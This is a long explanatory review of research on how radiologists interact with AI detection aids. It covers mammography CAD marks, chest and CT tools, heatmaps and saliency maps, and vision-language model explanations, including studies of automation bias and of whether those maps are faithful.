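With the software, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed before and missed 39 that they had found before. Nearly all the changes in their individual readings were from abnormal to normal, including 66 of the 68 changes to the first reading of a case and 102 of the 106 changes to the second. Radiologists more often wrongly dropped a case when the sign of cancer was subtle, such as a distortion in the pattern of the tissue, than when it was a cluster of calcifications.

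The software's threshold explains much of this. The researchers had set it to suit ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, and the software alone flagged 36% of the cases. The share of cases flagged by at least one radiologist was 59% without AI and 46% with it, so the radiologists' rate moved towards the software's.

The large gain in specificity would probably not carry over to a clinic. The radiologists who first read these mammograms in routine screening had a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 61%, so they made hardly any needless recalls that software could prevent. The drop in cancers detected might also be smaller there, because the software's threshold would be closer to the radiologists' own.

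### Unmarked films in 2004

Researchers had noticed false reassurance two decades earlier with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that put marks on mammograms. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 British film readers read 60 cases with the output of a CAD product called ImageChecker. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking either only the wrong places or nothing. The readers did unexpectedly badly, so the researchers asked 19 others to read the same films without marks.

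| What the software did with the cancer | Readers with marks who recalled it | Readers without marks who recalled it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The gap was largest on films with no marks at all. Even after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram, readers given marks recalled only 33% of the cancers on these films, compared with 54% for readers without marks. The comparison is imperfect because different people read in the two conditions and the researchers could not assign them at random. The readers given marks also did slightly worse on correctly marked cancers, which suggests they may have been less willing to recall women in general. That could explain part of the gap on unmarked films, but probably not all of it.

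These readers had good reason to believe that an unmarked film was normal. ImageChecker placed an average of about two marks on each case, most of them false, so unmarked films were unusual. All 20 readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included 6 to 11 unmarked normal films and only one or two unmarked cancers. In the new set, however, 9 of the 27 unmarked films showed cancer. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of marks may often have been more informative than their presence.

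The readers didn't seem to notice that the software had become much worse. Only ten returned a questionnaire about it. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful because fewer were distracting.

In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 people who were not radiologists as they searched for a target hidden in random visual noise. Some had help from simulated software that left 25% of the targets unmarked and marked 10% of the distractors. Under some conditions, the marks made people worse at the task. Similarly, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, accurate marks help people find rare cancers, but inaccurate marks make them miss more.

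### Overlooked or dismissed

Alberdi and colleagues proposed two ways in which a film with no marks could lead a reader to miss a cancer. She might stop searching too early and never look at it. Or she might see something doubtful and decide that it was harmless because the software had not marked it. In the second case she is using a detection tool to make a diagnosis, which its designers did not intend.

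Taib and colleagues favour the first explanation for their results. Hall quotes them as saying that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. When the AI missed a cancer, readers fixated (rested their gaze on a spot) 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. In a 25-second reading, that is 11 fixations instead of nearly 12. This difference seems too small to explain why a typical reader found only about half as many of these cancers with AI as without it, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it. A direct test would check whether readers' gaze landed on the cancers they failed to report.

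Jessie Gommers and colleagues in the Netherlands found stronger evidence that marks narrow the search. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI spent more time on the regions it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved modestly, so the narrower search did no net harm on those cases. However, Diagnostic Imaging (2025) notes that the set contained an unusually high share of cancers, which may have changed how the radiologists searched.

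Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on chest radiographs in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. Three radiologists read 180 films, 120 of them with a single nodule or mass, and saw simulated AI boxes on some. When a box correctly marked the abnormality, their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs than when they read the same films without boxes, and they took about five seconds longer. All three read with the boxes first, so they may also have been slower because the films were new to them. The researchers did not compare gaze on films where the box was missing.

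They did record the diagnoses on 12 such films, each with a nodule or mass and no box.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct without boxes | Correct when other films had boxes but this one did not |
|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 5 years | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 1 year | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The second radiologist seems to have followed the software almost completely. With boxes in use, this reader was right on 98% of the normal films without a box, up from 65%, but wrong on most of the films where the software had failed. The most experienced radiologist instead became more suspicious of films without a box, and this reader's accuracy on the normal ones fell from 94% to 73%. All three radiologists knew that the software was supposed to miss 20% of abnormalities. Three readers and 12 films are too few to show which reaction is typical, but an average over many readers could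 hide both.

### Maps for findings just below the threshold

One remedy would be to show a faint heatmap for findings that scored just below the threshold. This could work if most of the findings the AI misses score close to it. The three-hospital chest study gives some support, since one model's evidence for missed findings was often concentrated in the chest but too weak to reach the threshold.

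In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, ChestView's dotted boxes added about two false boxes for every additional nodule found. Lowering the threshold further usually adds more false boxes per nodule, because the remaining nodules look less distinctive. Marks also take time to check. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's readers needed a median of 25 seconds for cases without prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

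Taib and colleagues advise companies to choose thresholds that reduce missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false prompts, but they also advise against increasing the number of prompts. With any given model, missing fewer cancers means showing more prompts, so a company can meet both aims only by building a better model. False prompts are already a burden at some sites. In more than 30,000 mammography exams at the University of California, Los Angeles, a commercial AI raised more false alarms than radiologists did, especially among cases it rated as intermediate risk, according to Imaging Technology News (2025).

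Lowering the threshold doesn't help much if the model has no evidence for what it missed. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* reports that, in eye screening, a lower threshold recovered some of the missed diabetic eye disease with only a little extra reviewing. For macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, it recovered few missed cases and required much more reviewing. A hospital would have to test each type of finding separately to know whether faint maps were worth showing.

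Grading the colour might make extra marks easier to ignore. In a laboratory search task, people without medical training did somewhat better when the colour of each mark showed how likely that spot was to be a target than when the marks were all-or-nothing. But they did almost as well when only the spots above a threshold had graded colours. Marking the spots below it as well improved the AUC by about one percentage point, which could be chance.

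Another design shows a mark only when the reader clicks on a suspicious spot. The software can then use a lower threshold, because most of its false marks stay hidden. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) cites a study in which this design raised radiologists' AUC from 0.83 to 0.86 without increasing recalls. In the paper's own experiment, people without medical training searched artificial images for clusters of specks, and the hidden marks did not improve their sensitivity. When they clicked on a spot and no mark appeared, they kept it as a suspected cluster only 1% to 4% of the time. Dismissing the spot was nearly always right, because the software had marks for 36 of every 40 clusters.

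Clicking cannot help with an abnormality that the radiologist never notices. In the invented case, she would first have to suspect air around the left lung. If she then clicked there and the AI had missed the air, the lack of a mark could lead her to drop a correct finding.

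## What do radiologists do with these displays in hospitals?

Unlike most participants in the experiments, a radiologist at work can open an earlier scan or ask a colleague. Researchers have studied how radiologists use these displays at work by watching them, interviewing them and analysing hospital software records.

### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed 40 radiologists at Urbanside, their name for a teaching hospital in a large American city. Starting in January 2019, they observed for more than 500 hours over ten months, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud because they were also teaching students and junior doctors.

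Three departments used AI, each for a different task. In all three, radiologists formed their own opinion before viewing the AI's result, and none of the tools gave reasons for its results.

| Department | Task | What the AI displayed | What radiologists usually did when they disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Finding lung nodules on CT | A circle at the suspicious spot | Examined the spot closely and often changed their reading |
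| Breast | Finding cancers on mammograms | A star for a mass, a triangle for calcifications, a plus sign for both | Glanced at the spot and dismissed the mark |
| Paediatric | Judging a child's bone age from a hand radiograph | An age in years and months, with no location | Looked at the same film again and kept their own estimate |

In every department, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's in most of the cases the researchers observed. In the chest and breast departments, this was usually because the AI had marked something the radiologist had not.

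### How the chest radiologists tested a mark

Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation practices" for the ways an expert relates the AI's claim to her own. Only the chest radiologists developed these practices.

A chest radiologist clicked an icon, and the display jumped to the first circle. If she had not marked that spot herself, she enlarged it and scrolled back and forth through the neighbouring slices to see whether it was a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice, or a nodule, which ends abruptly. She then changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and opened earlier scans to see whether it had changed. In one case without AI, a radiologist became certain that a 3 mm nodule was harmless when she found it at the same size on a scan from five years earlier.

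One radiologist, Dr F, tried to work out what had misled the software into drawing two unexpected circles. She decided that they marked parts of the bones protruding from the chest, which can resemble nodules. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* lists similar causes of false marks on chest radiographs, including the shadows of nipples and shoulder blades and blood vessels that point straight towards the viewer. A radiologist who knows these causes can check for each of them.

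This kind of guess can be useful even if it is wrong about the AI. Dr F could not know whether the network had responded to the bone, but he could see that the spot was bone, which was enough to reject the mark.

Finally, she overruled the AI, agreed with it or combined the two opinions. For another radiologist, Dr T, the AI circled three spots that he had not flagged. He examined all three, rejected one and added the other two to his report.

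### What the circle contributed

Before they opened the AI's results, the chest radiologists went through each scan in thick slices and then thin ones, followed vessels, adjusted the contrast and compared old scans. The AI's circle only showed them where to repeat this work, but that could be valuable because they might have passed over that place the first time. Dr V said that the tool occasionally picked up something she had looked at and ignored. When it failed to load one afternoon, she messaged a technician, telephoned him when he did not answer, and read another case while she waited.

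A heatmap would probably have added little here. A plain circle was enough to show the radiologists where to look, and they could test the mark because CT let them see the spot from slice to slice. Some location was still necessary, since the bone age tool gave its users only a number and no particular place to look. The breast radiologists were also given locations, but they rarely tested them.

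Lebovitz and colleagues also found that the AI lengthened the work in all three departments, even on simple cases. The chest radiologists thought the extra time was worthwhile and felt more confident afterwards, including when they overruled the AI. But the researchers had no record of how the patients fared, so they could not say whether the changed readings were more accurate, or whether Dr T's two extra nodules were real.

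### Marks that breast radiologists dismissed

Each breast radiologist at Urbanside read the images of over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. If it takes 20 seconds to examine a mark properly, three unexpected marks would take up a third of that time.

The radiologists also could not tell why the AI had marked those spots. Dr C asked why it had marked some calcifications but not others that looked identical to her. Dr G said she ignored many of the marks because the tool picked up ordinary scars and stable calcifications. Some radiologists found the marks more helpful in very dense breasts, where small calcifications are hard to see.

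Lebovitz and colleagues call this way of working "unengaged", but a quick dismissal is sometimes reasonable. Dr Z rejected one mark because earlier images showed that the mass had been there for years. Someone who has already examined a spot gains little by examining it again. The risk is that a radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false marks may dismiss marks just as quickly in places she has not examined.

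The breast radiologists also said that a missing mark would not change their minds. Dr I said that if something looked worrying, the absence of a mark could not justify cancelling a biopsy. Taib's British readers, by contrast, recalled fewer cancers when the software had missed them. Radiologists may not act as they say they would, and Urbanside's radiologists also had years of experience with a tool they had come to think unhelpful.

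### A question that a heatmap could answer

To judge bone age, a radiologist compares a child's hand radiograph with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The AI gave more precise answers, such as 11 years 8 months, and nobody in the department could explain how it arrived at the months. In one case, Dr D estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the AI's estimate was close to 10. She looked again at the radiograph and the textbook, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

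The radiologists wanted to know which bones the AI relied on. One of them gave little weight to the wrist because its bones vary more between children, and Dr D said they might disagree with the AI if it was using the wrist. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published material that the algorithm could produce saliency maps, but the hospital had not installed them.

A map could have helped with this question. The wrist and the fingertips are far enough apart for even a coarse map to separate them, and the radiologists had a medical reason for trusting the fingertips more than the wrist. A faithful map with colour over the wrist would have given Dr D grounds to discount the answer. The map still would not have shown whether the boy's bone age was 8 or 10.

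### Why only one department tested the AI

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to question an AI if it reduces their uncertainty, they have time, and their other images are rich enough to examine in several ways. All three explanations are plausible, but the study cannot separate them because the departments differed in software, workload and task. The chest tool may also have been right more often, which could explain the difference.

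If the richness of the images matters, chest radiographs are a difficult case, because they are much closer to the hand film than to CT. In the invented case, the radiologist can adjust the contrast and look for an earlier film, but she cannot scroll past the rib to see whether the density continues as a vessel. A side view would help if the hospital took one. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest radiograph AI in clinical use, notes that most such tools consider only the frontal image, so a side view gives her information that the AI did not have. In that study, the AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who used it.

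Breast radiologists make a similar check. One radiologist interviewed for *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025) described marks that had no matching abnormality in the other view of the same breast and turned out to be normal tissue. Another complained that the AI could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones. Because the earlier mammograms have not influenced the AI's marks, they are useful for checking them.

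### Chest radiographs in Glasgow

In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed hospital staff in Glasgow before and after their hospitals introduced Qure.ai's qXR. The software flagged chest radiographs with signs of lung cancer so that radiologists could report them sooner. They interviewed 16 people beforehand, eight of them radiologists, and interviewed 14 again at least five months after the software arrived.

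One radiologist said the software sometimes wrongly flagged the hilum (the root of the lung) in young patients. The radiologist would have called those films normal, but saved them because of the flags and asked a colleague to look. The check was therefore a second doctor's opinion, which took up that doctor's time as well.

The radiologists in Glasgow said they had become confident disagreeing with the software, though they worried about less experienced colleagues. One had seen people arrange a CT scan based on the AI's report without spending enough time on the film themselves. The same radiologist had found several cancers that the software missed, including a significant nodule on a film it had labelled normal. Steel and colleagues interviewed only volunteers, so radiologists who took little notice of the software may be missing from their account.

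Doctors who are not radiologists may depend more on the location a heatmap shows. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* (2026), family doctors who used AI on chest radiographs said the heatmap helped them locate single abnormalities. But they found that the software reported too much, and many preferred to wait for the radiologist's report before acting.

### Two years of falling disagreement

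Software logs record what radiologists did, without relying on their memory as interviews do. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, analysed 117,063 CT scans from an American hospital system that introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022. The scans were for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert, with a preview of the key slice and a heatmap over the suspicious region.

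Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate was stable. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the drop could be due to learning or automation bias. Telling which requires knowing how many flags were wrong, and the logs do not record that. If about 12 in every 100 flags were false, the radiologists may have learned to reject the right ones. If 30 were false and radiologists rejected only 12, they accepted at least 18 false flags. Repeat scans cannot show which explanation is correct, because only 3.8% of the patients scanned with AI had one within 30 days, and treatment may have dissolved a clot by then.

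The logs also record how often radiologists rested the cursor on an alert. Those who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's flags, while those who did it for 8% and those who did it for 45% each agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the least active group was bypassing the AI and the most active group was vetting it. This explanation is reasonable but speculative, because cursor movements don't show whether someone examined the clot. A radiologist could ignore the preview and still read the whole scan carefully.

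Individual radiologists differed from one another far more than these groups did. Using the same software, some rejected half of the flags and others accepted nearly all of them, so how much a radiologist checks evidently depends a great deal on the individual.

### How long a check may take

In *From resistance to reliance* (2026), Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich who had used AI. All 18 said that time affected whether they would use a tool. Three said they would tolerate some false flags if they could check them quickly and the AI caught things that people miss. They gave the example of pulmonary embolism, where missing a clot is much worse than looking at a normal vessel twice.

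Half of the 18 wanted transparency, meaning they wanted to know who had made the software, how it reached its conclusions and what might make it fail. Most did not want every technical detail. Several compared the software with a CT or MRI scanner, which they understand well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. A heatmap on one patient's film provides little of this general knowledge about the tool.

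False alerts can use up whatever time a tool saves. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), 65 radiologists who read scans remotely answered questions about software that looks for bleeding in the brain. A third (22) agreed that the time spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits, and only about one in ten said the tool shortened their reading time.

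Overlays can also slow down radiologists who don't trust the areas left unmarked. *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) reports that the two radiologists in the study seemed to double-check both the areas the AI marked and the areas it didn't, which took extra time.

### Poor maps and an accurate model

A small study in Padua, Italy, shows how a poor heatmap can affect opinions of the AI that produced it. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, built a model to recognise a group of genetic muscle diseases on MRI scans. The model was about 95% accurate. They then asked seven radiologists, most of them trainees or clinical researchers, to outline the diseased muscle on five images and comment on the model's saliency maps for them.

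The radiologists called the maps "very broad and generic" and said too much of the colour lay outside the relevant muscles. None agreed that the maps avoided highlighting irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

Their criticism of the maps was fair. On average, only 30% of a map's total value fell inside the area a senior radiologist had outlined, and the share ranged from 6% to 80% across images. The maps also did badly on faithfulness. Blurring the most highlighted parts of the images changed the model's predictions hardly more than blurring the least highlighted parts.

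Distrust of the model itself is harder to justify, since it was usually right. Radiologists who rejected its answers because of its maps would reject many correct ones. But the study measured opinions, not decisions about patients. The question is also ambiguous, because the researchers say it measures trust in the model's explanations, while the answers on the form refer to trust in the model.

One radiologist found a use for a map that did not fit expectations, praising it for identifying the healthier part of the muscle, which made the diseased part easier to recognise. This may have been a sensible way to use the map, but the model was not trained to point out healthy muscle.

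Other groups have reacted less strongly. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), 26 medical experts judged Grad-CAM and LIME maps of chest images. They found the maps reasonably relevant but were neutral about whether the maps increased their trust, and they wanted to know why the AI had marked those areas. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), radiographers who write reports disagreed with the AI's heatmap 45.8% of the time and agreed with it perfectly 22.2%.

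*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven studies of medical imaging and found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of them. Greater trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and asking doctors how much they trust a tool does not show whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A prompt or a second opinion

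When the Urbanside chest radiologists disagreed with the AI, they used its circles as prompts to look again and based their decision on the image. The radiologist in Glasgow who asked a colleague about the hilum did the same.

When the AI agreed with the chest radiologists, they used it as evidence that they were right and moved quickly to the final report. Dr W said that if neither the radiologist nor the AI found any nodules, "then okay, we're good!" The radiologists in the brain haemorrhage survey were also much more willing to trust the AI when it agreed with them.

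Radiologists do not have time to investigate every case where the AI's finding matches their own. But a match is weaker evidence, even from an accurate AI, if the AI tends to make the same mistakes as the radiologist, and the heatmap does not show whether it does.

In the invented case, the outcome may therefore depend on what the radiologist thought before she saw the patch. If she had thought the density was the end of the rib, the patch would conflict with her reading, and she might adjust the contrast, look for an old film or ask a colleague. If she had already suspected a nodule, the patch would fit her reading, and she would probably request the CT scan without these checks, even if an archived film from ten years ago showed the same density.

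## Are newer kinds of explanation easier to check?

When a highlighted patch matches a radiologist's first impression, she tends to stop checking, partly because a patch gives her so little to check. Developers have proposed displays that give her more. Some models write a report and link each sentence to a place on the film, some calculate their score directly from the map they display, and some redraw the film to show what would change the score. Researchers have mostly compared these displays with radiologists' outlines, and have less often tested whether radiologists catch more errors with them.

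### A box for each sentence

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, so it can answer a question about a radiograph or draft a report on it. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 also links each sentence of its draft to a region of the image. A hospital in Alicante and its partners, including Microsoft, built a public collection for training such models, according to El Español's *Inteligencia artificial contra el error humano* (2026). Radiologists described the findings on 4,555 chest radiographs and marked where each finding was. The hospital's head of radiology, Joaquín Galant, expects this to lead to clearer reports that doctors can verify.

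A sentence paired with a box on the image may be easier to check than a heatmap, because its claim is more specific. If an AI-drafted report describes a little fluid at the base of the left lung and the box is there, the radiologist knows what to look for as well as where. She can reject the sentence if the corner between the lung and the ribs is still sharp.

But the model may not return a box. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a test in which MAIRA-2 was asked to locate findings on films from a Vietnamese collection. It returned no box for 129 of 443 requests, including 34 for consolidation and 26 for an enlarged heart. It was less accurate on these films than most of the methods it was compared with, although locating a given phrase is not its main task.

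General-purpose chat models can also give the location of a finding. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai and Kavishwar (2025) laid a grid over radiographs from CheXlocalize and asked the models for coordinates. Averaged over nine findings, GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1% and Google's medical model MedGemma 17.7%. A conventional network trained for the task reached 59.9% and radiologists 80.1%. Newer models may do better, but a radiologist who followed GPT-5's coordinates would have looked in the wrong place about half the time.

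### The Hyderabad audit

Software can also make a heatmap from a vision-language model's attention, the weights that the model gives to each patch of the image as it produces its answer. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared such heatmaps with radiologists' markings on images from three public collections and an extra group of patients with air around the lung. They tested four models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5.

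MAIRA-2's maps overlapped best with the markings, followed by MedGemma's. The researchers also built templates from the average position of each finding, using no information about the patient. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian press account, reports that the models' maps were no more accurate than these templates on typical cases. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the disease from the film only when it was somewhere unusual. This resembles Qiu's result with moved boxes, although the models are of a different kind.

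The maps therefore contain some information about the patient in the cases where a radiologist is least able to guess where the disease is. A highlight in an unusual place may deserve more attention than one in the usual place, but the audit doesn't quite show this, because the researchers sorted the cases by where the disease was and not by where the highlight fell.

Two radiologists also judged maps for 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's to MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's ranked higher on overlap. According to The New Indian Express, the researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful because radiologists need to see the tissue around an abnormality to judge its extent. That may be true when the abnormality is real. When the AI flags something that isn't there, a broader map covers more normal anatomy that could be mistaken for disease. The radiologists' preference also doesn't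 show that the maps help anyone reject an error.

The maps also located disease less accurately when the researchers removed the diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, thinks the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, a model that wrongly diagnosed pneumonia would highlight the area where pneumonia usually appears.

### Whether the answer came from the film

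An ordinary classifier works only from the image, but a vision-language model also receives a question and may answer from that alone. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight systems with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They kept each question but swapped the image for another patient's. A model that first answered correctly should keep its answer if the new image has the same label for the finding, and change it if the label is the opposite.

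| System | Correct on all questions | Correct answers that changed, same label | Correct answers that changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |

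LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question, whatever film it received. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. The three best systems clearly used the film, but when the correct answer reversed, they repeated their original answer on about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. The model in the last row received no film but outscored two models that did.

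Lotfinia and colleagues also compared the systems with two radiologists on 200 films, half of them without the finding in question. The radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, and the systems 50% to 73%. The systems that used the image falsely reported the finding on 40% to 49% of the films without it. On another set of 80 films, all showing the finding, the model that always answers yes scored 100%, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. A company could therefore make its software appear to beat radiologists by testing it only on patients who have the disease.

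The researchers then covered the area that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. The three best multimodal systems changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of their correct answers. When radiologists read covered films, one radiologist changed 38% of the answers they had got right, and another changed 13%. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked box, and one radiologist rated only half of the boxes as accurate, so an answer that stays the same after the covering may still be based on the film.

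### Comparing the colours with what changed the answer

Even if a model uses the film, the colours may not show which part. In *Attention Without Grounding*, the study whose Grad-CAM controls Qiu described, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how the answer changed. For three versions of MedGemma, the rank correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on the answer ran from −0.050 to −0.168, so brighter patches were, if anything, slightly less important than dim ones. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the film 99.1% of the time, so there was almost no effect for its map to match.

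They also found that no method placed more than 22% of a vision-language model's map inside the radiologists' outlines. But Grad-CAM on an ordinary chest classifier, the control, placed only about 21% there, so the low figure is weaker evidence against the vision-language model's maps than it seems. The covering test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how tightly a radiologist drew the outline.

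When a heatmap misses the disease, either the map or the model may be at fault, and Saporta and colleagues could not tell which. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only questions where the marked area affected the model's answer. The model had to answer correctly, change its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the marked area, and keep its answer when the editor altered the rest of the film. In these cases, a faithful map should highlight the marked area.

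The final test covered 3,940 cases, six models and 11 methods. When the models answered directly, Grad-CAM's average overlap with the marked area, measured as intersection over union, was 34% on one collection, 20% on another and 9% on a third. One method covered nearly all of the marked area by highlighting most of the film.

Xiong and colleagues proposed a method called MedFocus. It outlines 11 anatomical structures, such as the heart and each lung, blacks out one or more at a time, and measures how much the probability of the model's answer drops. It gives the structure with the largest effect as the explanation, so the reader gets a name as well as a box. On the same three collections, it reached 54%, 33% and 15%. If no structure makes much difference when blacked out, MedFocus marks the whole film, which is a useful warning that the answer may not depend on any particular structure.

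For the man with the density by his first rib, MedFocus would probably name the right lung, which wouldn't help the radiologist tell whether the density is a nodule or part of the rib. The test also provides little evidence about errors, because Xiong and colleagues discarded every wrong answer. Only 4.9% of the questions passed all three filters for Lingshu-7B, a medical model, and 2.3% passed for the general model it came from. Some of the rest may have failed because the editor removed the finding badly, but correct answers that depend cleanly on the marked area still seem uncommon.

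### When the map is the calculation

All of these maps come from a separate computation on a model that nobody designed to be explained. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, changed the model instead. Their software cuts a film of 512 × 512 pixels into 64 squares, and the same network scores each square without seeing the others. The score for the film is the average of the 64 scores:

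Z = (1/64) × Σ_i z_i

Here z_i is the score of square i, which is positive if the square counts towards the finding and negative if it counts against the finding. A last step converts Z into a probability. The map colours each square by its z_i, with red for positive scores, blue for negative scores and pale shades for scores near zero.

The cells of a class activation map also add up to the score, but each cell depends on a much larger part of the film than it covers, so the map can show evidence in the wrong place. In MedicalPatchNet, each square's score depends only on the pixels inside it, so its map always places evidence in the square it came from. The map also keeps the evidence against a finding, which Grad-CAM removes.

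This allows a check that the orange patch doesn't. A probability of 78% corresponds to Z = 1.27, so the contributions of the 64 squares must add up to about 81. Suppose the square over the density contributes 51, the square with the metal letter 30, and the others cancel out. Without the letter's 30, the total is 51, Z is 0.80 and the probability is 69%. If the hospital's threshold is 75%, the radiologist can see that the flag depends on the metal letter.

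The design barely reduced accuracy. After training on 223,414 chest radiographs, MedicalPatchNet had an average AUC of 0.907, against 0.908 for the same network applied to whole films. This is somewhat surprising, because no single square contains a whole heart and the model can't compare one lung with the other. The average covers 14 labels, so it could hide a loss on a few of them.

The highest point on its map fell inside the radiologists' outlines 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. If the measures are comparable, 48.5% is still far below the 80.1% that Gosai and Kavishwar give for radiologists on nine findings from the same collection, and below the 59.9% they give for a conventional network. A faithful map can miss the disease because the model may have relied on something else.

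Like Grad-CAM's cells, the squares are too large to separate a small nodule from a rib, since each is 5 cm across on a film 40 cm wide. The software can shift the grid and average the results to get a smoother map. This takes 16 runs with shifts of 16 pixels and 4,096 with shifts of one pixel. The smoother map looks more precise, but its values no longer add up to the score on the screen, which comes from the unshifted grid.

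Wienholt and colleagues evaluated classification and location, but not whether radiologists reject more false flags with the map. The map should show when a flag depends on a marker or a drain. It would help little when something that looks like a nodule causes a false flag, because the resemblance that makes the radiologist unsure would also turn the square over that spot red.

### Films altered to change the score

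A highlighted patch on a heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not what it is, while an altered image could show both. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used a second network that compresses a radiograph into a set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Their method finds how to shift those numbers to raise or lower the classifier's score, rebuilds the image at each step, and plays the results as a short animation.

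In the invented case, the radiologist would watch her patient's film change as the nodule score dropped. If the round density faded, the classifier was probably responding to it, but if the end of the rib changed shape, she would have reason to doubt the flag. This explanation is more specific than the example images in the Johns Hopkins experiment, which came from other patients.

Cohen and colleagues tested this with two radiologists, who judged 240 flags, half of them false, using traditional maps and then the animations. The radiologists rated their confidence in each flag on a five-point scale. With the animations, their confidence was 0.15 points higher on average for true flags and 0.04 points higher for false flags. The increase for false flags could easily be chance.

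The animations separated true flags from false ones slightly better than maps did, but only because they raised radiologists' confidence in the true ones. They did not lower confidence in the false flags, as an explanation that exposed errors would have. The gain on true flags was also small, about a sixth of the typical spread in the ratings. The animations probably failed to expose errors for the same reason that heatmaps can look plausible when the AI is wrong. If a scar triggered the nodule score, the scar fades as the score falls, just as a real nodule would.

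### Reasons in words

A vision-language model, unlike a heatmap, can give a reason for its finding in words, and the radiologist can check that reason against the image.

LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen* reports that researchers in Munich, Karlsruhe and Bayreuth tested whether step-by-step reasoning from an AI helps radiologists. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. All the radiologists judged real cases, with images such as CT or MRI scans, and wrote a diagnosis in their own words. One group had no AI. The others saw output from a vision-language model, which was either a single diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation covering the image features, the clinical clues and the reasons for excluding alternatives.

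The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. Single diagnoses and lists of several diagnoses helped less. When the AI was wrong, radiologists followed its lists more often, which the researchers interpret as automation bias. They suggest that a list seems to cover every possibility, so doctors think less about what it leaves out.

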